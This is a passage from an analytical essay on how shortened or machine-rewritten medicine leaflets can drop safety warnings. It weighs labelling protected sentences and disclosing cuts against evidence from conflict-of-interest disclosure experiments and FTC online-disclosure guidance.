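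The software could help by keeping each sentence in the leaflet by default until the author approves its removal, and by not offering a button that approves every removal at once. An author who ran out of time after reviewing 30 entries would then publish a leaflet that was too long. That is usually less serious than leaving out the potassium warning, though an employer who had paid for a short leaflet might disagree.

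A publisher could also test whether its authors read the list. Raka and colleagues propose training doctors on notes with planted errors, then comparing how many errors they think they caught with how many they actually caught. Similarly, a publisher could occasionally add a proposal to cut the pregnancy warning and see whether the author refuses. It would have to keep such a cut from ever reaching patients, and authors would probably resent frequent tests.

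Even an author who reads every entry judges it by her own idea of what matters. The eye surgeons made 63 deletions and 43 additions in the drafts, and one removed a sentence saying that medicines used during surgery might cause drowsiness. The sentence may have been a distraction in that answer, but a patient who planned to drive home would have wanted it. The leaflet's author might also be happy to cut the storage temperature, so returning the decision to authors may not help the van driver.

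### Giving the absent author a say

None of these measures works when the patient's own tool does the rewriting. Sending every list to the manufacturer wouldn't solve the problem, since 10,000 patients could produce 10,000 different rewrites. The company would also learn what each patient was reading. The author would have to say in advance, in the leaflet itself, what should be kept.

For example, the manufacturer could label certain sentences as ones that rewriting tools must not drop. Suppose it labels the sentences about potassium, facial swelling and the kidney test. The tool copies these three word for word and simplifies everything else. The rewrite grows from 31 words to 48, still well below the original 75. Ordinary software can check the result by searching for the three sentences, so no model is needed to determine whether a fact survived.

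The patient would have to read "facial swelling" instead of "your face swells", but getting back the instruction to stop treatment is worth that small inconvenience. The original wording would be a bigger drawback in a sentence like the one about "acute/chronic" exercise, because the reader turned to the tool to avoid exactly that wording. The tool could also reword labelled sentences, but then someone would have to check that the meaning hadn't changed, and such checks are prone to error.

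The scheme also depends on the companies that make rewriting tools respecting the labels, and a patient who found the labels annoying could switch to a tool that ignored them. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might label all nine sentences, which would leave nothing to shorten. A limit of three labels would prevent that, but the manufacturer would then have to choose one ranking of its sentences for all patients, and storage would again rank too low.

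Some authors would also abuse the labels. An online pharmacy could protect the line about its special offers and leave the line about telephone sales unprotected. So the tool should probably treat a label as a request, tell the reader who made it, and let the reader hide the labelled sentence. The reader asked for the shorter text and has a better claim than the author to decide what his copy contains.

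The tool's maker could give authors a smaller role by publishing counts of how often the tool's rewrites drop each sentence. If four rewrites in ten dropped the potassium warning, the drug's manufacturer could label that sentence or word it more forcefully, without seeing anyone's rewrite. But the manufacturer would find out only after many patients had read a leaflet without the warning.

Authors could also label a sentence with the readers it is for. The manufacturer knows that heat spoils the tablets but not who keeps them in a van. The patient's own tool may have a record of his job but no information about the effect of heat. If the storage sentence were labelled "for anyone who keeps tablets somewhere hot", a tool with a record of the van could keep the sentence for him and drop it for most other people. The driver would need to have told the tool about his van and be willing to let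 it store that information.

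## Whether disclosure invites deeper cuts

A writer who hesitates to cut the potassium warning may stop hesitating once she knows that patients can open the full leaflet with one click. If enough writers think this way, keeping the full text within reach could make the short versions worse. The objection runs:

1. A cut costs the rewriter or publisher less when the reader can undo it.
2. The publisher gains by moving unwelcome content out of first sight.
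3. Few readers follow it there.
4. So the first layer gets worse.

The evidence for premise 3 is strong, since only one or two software shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. The other steps are less certain.

### How much cheaper a cut should be

Layered disclosure is partly meant to make cutting less harmful. A writer can more comfortably leave out the storage temperature if the van driver can look it up. But the writer may cut too much if she overestimates how many people will look.

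In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 36 learned the missing fact because of a list of cuts. The other 964 were as badly off as if the rewriter had cut it silently. A careful writer would therefore treat a listed cut as about 96% as harmful as a silent one, but one who thinks "it's all in the full leaflet" may treat it as harmless.

When so few patients recover the fact, a slight increase in cutting cancels the benefit. Suppose rewriters drop an important warning from 20% of leaflets when there is no list. Patients are no worse off with a list only if:

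share of leaflets without the warning × (1 − share of patients who recover it) ≤ 20%

When 3.6% of patients recover the warning, the share of leaflets without it can rise only to 20.7%. If patients can read the entries without clicking, 18% recover it in the same example, and the share can rise to 24.4%. So the objection holds against a folded list if writers' behaviour changes even slightly, but it takes a larger change to hold against a list in plain view.

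### Advisers who came clean

The closest experiments concern advice rather than editing. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers whose personal gain conflicted with their duty to their clients. The usual remedy is to make advisers disclose such a conflict of interest so their clients can allow for it.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full design. In the first experiment, 147 students played adviser or estimator. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and a note under their suggestion either disclosed this incentive or didn't.

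The second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four rounds and wrote the disclosure by hand. Both experiments paid advisers for an honest private estimate, so the researchers could measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

| Average result | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
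| Coins: adviser's exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coins: estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: adviser's exaggeration | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: estimator's markdown of the advice | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

(The house figures for a shared interest come from pairs without a disclosure.)

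The warning led estimators to discount the advice on house prices by about $14,000 more, but the advisers' suggestions had risen by about $19,000. Estimators therefore earned over a third less with disclosure than without it, although it was supposed to protect them.

The coin result is less clear. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed their guesses towards the true value. With a disclosed conflict, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off. The fall in earnings also just missed statistical significance (p = .052). The house experiment is better evidence because people judged the prices more accurately without help.

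Cain proposes two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it. In *moral licensing*, they feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

Other studies have found that disclosure improves advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite three, by Church and Kuang, Koch and Schmidt, and Sah. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory results are mixed and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the harm from disclosure. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying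 on purpose.

That reply is somewhat persuasive in medicine, where bias is often unintentional, but it comes from one of the original researchers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Whether disclosure helps or harms seems to depend on the setting, and Cain himself warned against concluding that it is generally counterproductive.

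### From advice to deletions

Much of this doesn't carry over to a good list of cuts. Estimators learned from the warnings why the advice might be wrong, but not by how much. If an adviser had been required to add "my honest estimate is $17", the estimator could have used that figure. The entry "No potassium supplements" is more like that estimate, because it supplies the missing fact. Patients who see only the flag "This is a shortened version" are closer to the estimators' position, with a reason to doubt the text but nothing to correct it with.

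Strategic exaggeration doesn't apply well to rewriters either. An adviser who expects a $5 markdown can add $5 first, but the chance that a patient will look up one cut warning gives a rewriter no similar reason to cut another.

The main worry is moral licensing. An editor may excuse a cut because the reader can open the full leaflet, much as an adviser may excuse biased advice because the client knew how he was paid. But the excuse matters most to someone with something to gain. In the experiment with houses, when advisers and estimators had the same interest, disclosing this made no significant difference to the advice. So these experiments give little reason to expect a disinterested editor at a public health body to cut more because of a link to the full text, though she might still become careless.

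Researchers could easily test directly whether disclosure invites deeper cuts. They could give writers the same leaflet to shorten, tell half of them that patients will have a link to the original, and compare which warnings each group keeps.

### Why silence doesn't look like bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt premise 2, that the publisher gains from hiding unwelcome facts. If readers treat silence as bad news, hiding a fact shouldn't help the publisher.

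Suppose five blood-pressure tablets cause dizziness in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of patients. Each manufacturer can publish its true figure or say nothing, but can't lie. If patients assume that a silent manufacturer has the average rate, 6%, the manufacturers with 2% and 4% will publish. The silent tablets now average 8%, so the manufacturer with 6% publishes too. That raises the silent average to 9%, so the manufacturer with 8% also publishes. Only the worst tablet is left, and patients correctly infer that its rate is 10%.

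Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this prediction in a simple game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to act without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

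The experiment therefore supports premise 2 better than the theory does. Whether the premise holds also depends on which fact the publisher wants to hide. A manufacturer might gain by moving the "1 in 10" figure for dizziness to a lower layer, and a shop that sells supplements might prefer to leave out the potassium warning, but nobody gains much by hiding the storage temperature.

Patients are also in a worse position than the receivers, who at least knew that a sender had information. The patient doesn't know that the original leaflet mentioned a kidney test, so she has no reason to suspect an omission, and she won't get feedback in time to learn from it. A column on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence", and an itemised list of cuts does roughly that. An unmarked link may do the reverse, because readers can assume that any missing details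 are probably on the other page.

### What a link can't repair

US advertising law limits what a publisher can gain this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising, including advertisements that mislead by omission. Under *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC's staff guidance on online advertising, advertisers must consider the whole advertisement, including its text, product name and pictures. A disclosure can qualify a claim but can't make up for a false one. If the disclosure contradicts an important claim, the advertiser has to change the claim.

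Under the guidance, advertisers should also put a qualification into the claim where practical, and should never put a necessary disclosure only in the terms of use. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Revises Online Advertising Disclosure Guidelines* (2013) interprets this as allowing a link only when the advertiser can't make the disclosure any other way. According to MarTech's *FTC Updates “.Com Disclosure” Online Ad Guidelines*, links are unsuitable for anything integral to a claim, including "important health and safety information".

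An advertiser that does use a link should label it to show what the information is and why it matters. The advertiser should also monitor how many people click and change the design accordingly. This addresses premise 3, because a company that knows almost nobody clicks can't comfortably rely on the link. The FTC's ultimate test is whether the information is "actually conveyed to consumers". If no clear disclosure is possible, the advertisement shouldn't run.

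The 2013 text replaced guidance from May 2000, and lawyers still use its main tests. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) includes checks on whether an advertiser can put the information into the claim itself, and whether any separate disclosure is close to the claim and "unavoidable". The guidance is not binding law and covers only disclosures under laws the FTC enforces. A pharmacy's leaflet isn't an advertisement, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy.

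Some psychological evidence supports the rule. Cain describes an experiment, run with Moore, in which 112 students saw suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low before answering questions on topics such as the population of the United States. Some were also warned that the source of the suggestion was trying to push them in that direction, but the warnings had no significant effect on their answers. A link to the right number would surely have helped those who opened it, but a vague caution doesn't seem to undo a first impression.

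Regulators can weaken this protection by accepting a way to get the full text in place of the text itself, as they do with broadcast drug advertisements. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is easy to agree on because the people who disclose can mostly carry on as before.

### Which deletions could stand behind a link

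The first layer must therefore be acceptable on its own. Someone who reads only the short version should not come away with an important false belief or miss something they need to know to avoid serious harm. The potassium warning falls under the second condition, which goes further than the ban on misleading claims.

| Deleted fact | Behind a link? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No potassium supplements | No | A patient could follow every line of the rewrite and still come to harm |
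| Kidney test after two weeks | Only if the clinic books it | Nothing would prompt the patient to look |
| Never double a missed dose | Yes, under "Missed a dose?" | The missed dose itself raises the question |
| Store below 25 °C | Yes, under a label that mentions heat | Most patients keep their tablets indoors |

The missed-dose warning is the hardest to decide. Some patients will take two tablets without looking anything up, so if a double dose of this drug were dangerous, the warning would have to move up into the visible text. Putting the storage instruction behind a link saves hardly any space, because "Store below 25 °C" is barely longer than a link label that mentions heat. A writer with only this leaflet to shorten might as well print the instruction so that the van driver doesn't have to click.

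The instruction to stop the tablets, one of the blurred facts, also fails the test, because the line "Get help if your face swells" would still mislead readers if the instruction were behind a link. The "1 in 10" figure for dizziness could go behind a link, since the rewrite already warns that dizziness may occur.

Restoring the potassium warning, the kidney test and the instruction to stop adds only 16 words to the rewrite, but someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm. The rule improves the first layer by holding the rewriter to a standard, and it leaves readers to judge only the cuts where a mistake would not be dangerous.

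### Whether silent cutting would be any better

Defenders of visible deletion can reply that a publisher who wants to hide the dizziness figure has the same reason to hide it without a link. In the house experiment, advisers with an undisclosed conflict exaggerated about three-fifths as much as those who disclosed one, so most of the exaggeration came from the conflict, which would exist even if nobody disclosed it.

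Silent cutting also leaves less evidence. If a pharmacy publishes its lists of cuts, a pharmacist can check 50 of them to see whether side effects are cut more often than special offers. The French regulator could count the steps needed to reach Google's explanations because the pages were available. With a silent rewrite, an investigator has to find the original and notice what is missing.

This is a good argument against abolishing the link, but it doesn't show that the link has no effect on how writers behave. Evidence of abuse deters only publishers who expect someone to check.

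A publisher can keep the link and remove much of the temptation to cut more by approving the short version as though the link didn't exist. The writer could finish the short version before learning whether patients will have access to the original. A pharmacist would then read it on paper, without the link or the list of cuts, and reject it if she wouldn't give it to a patient who had no other information about the tablets.
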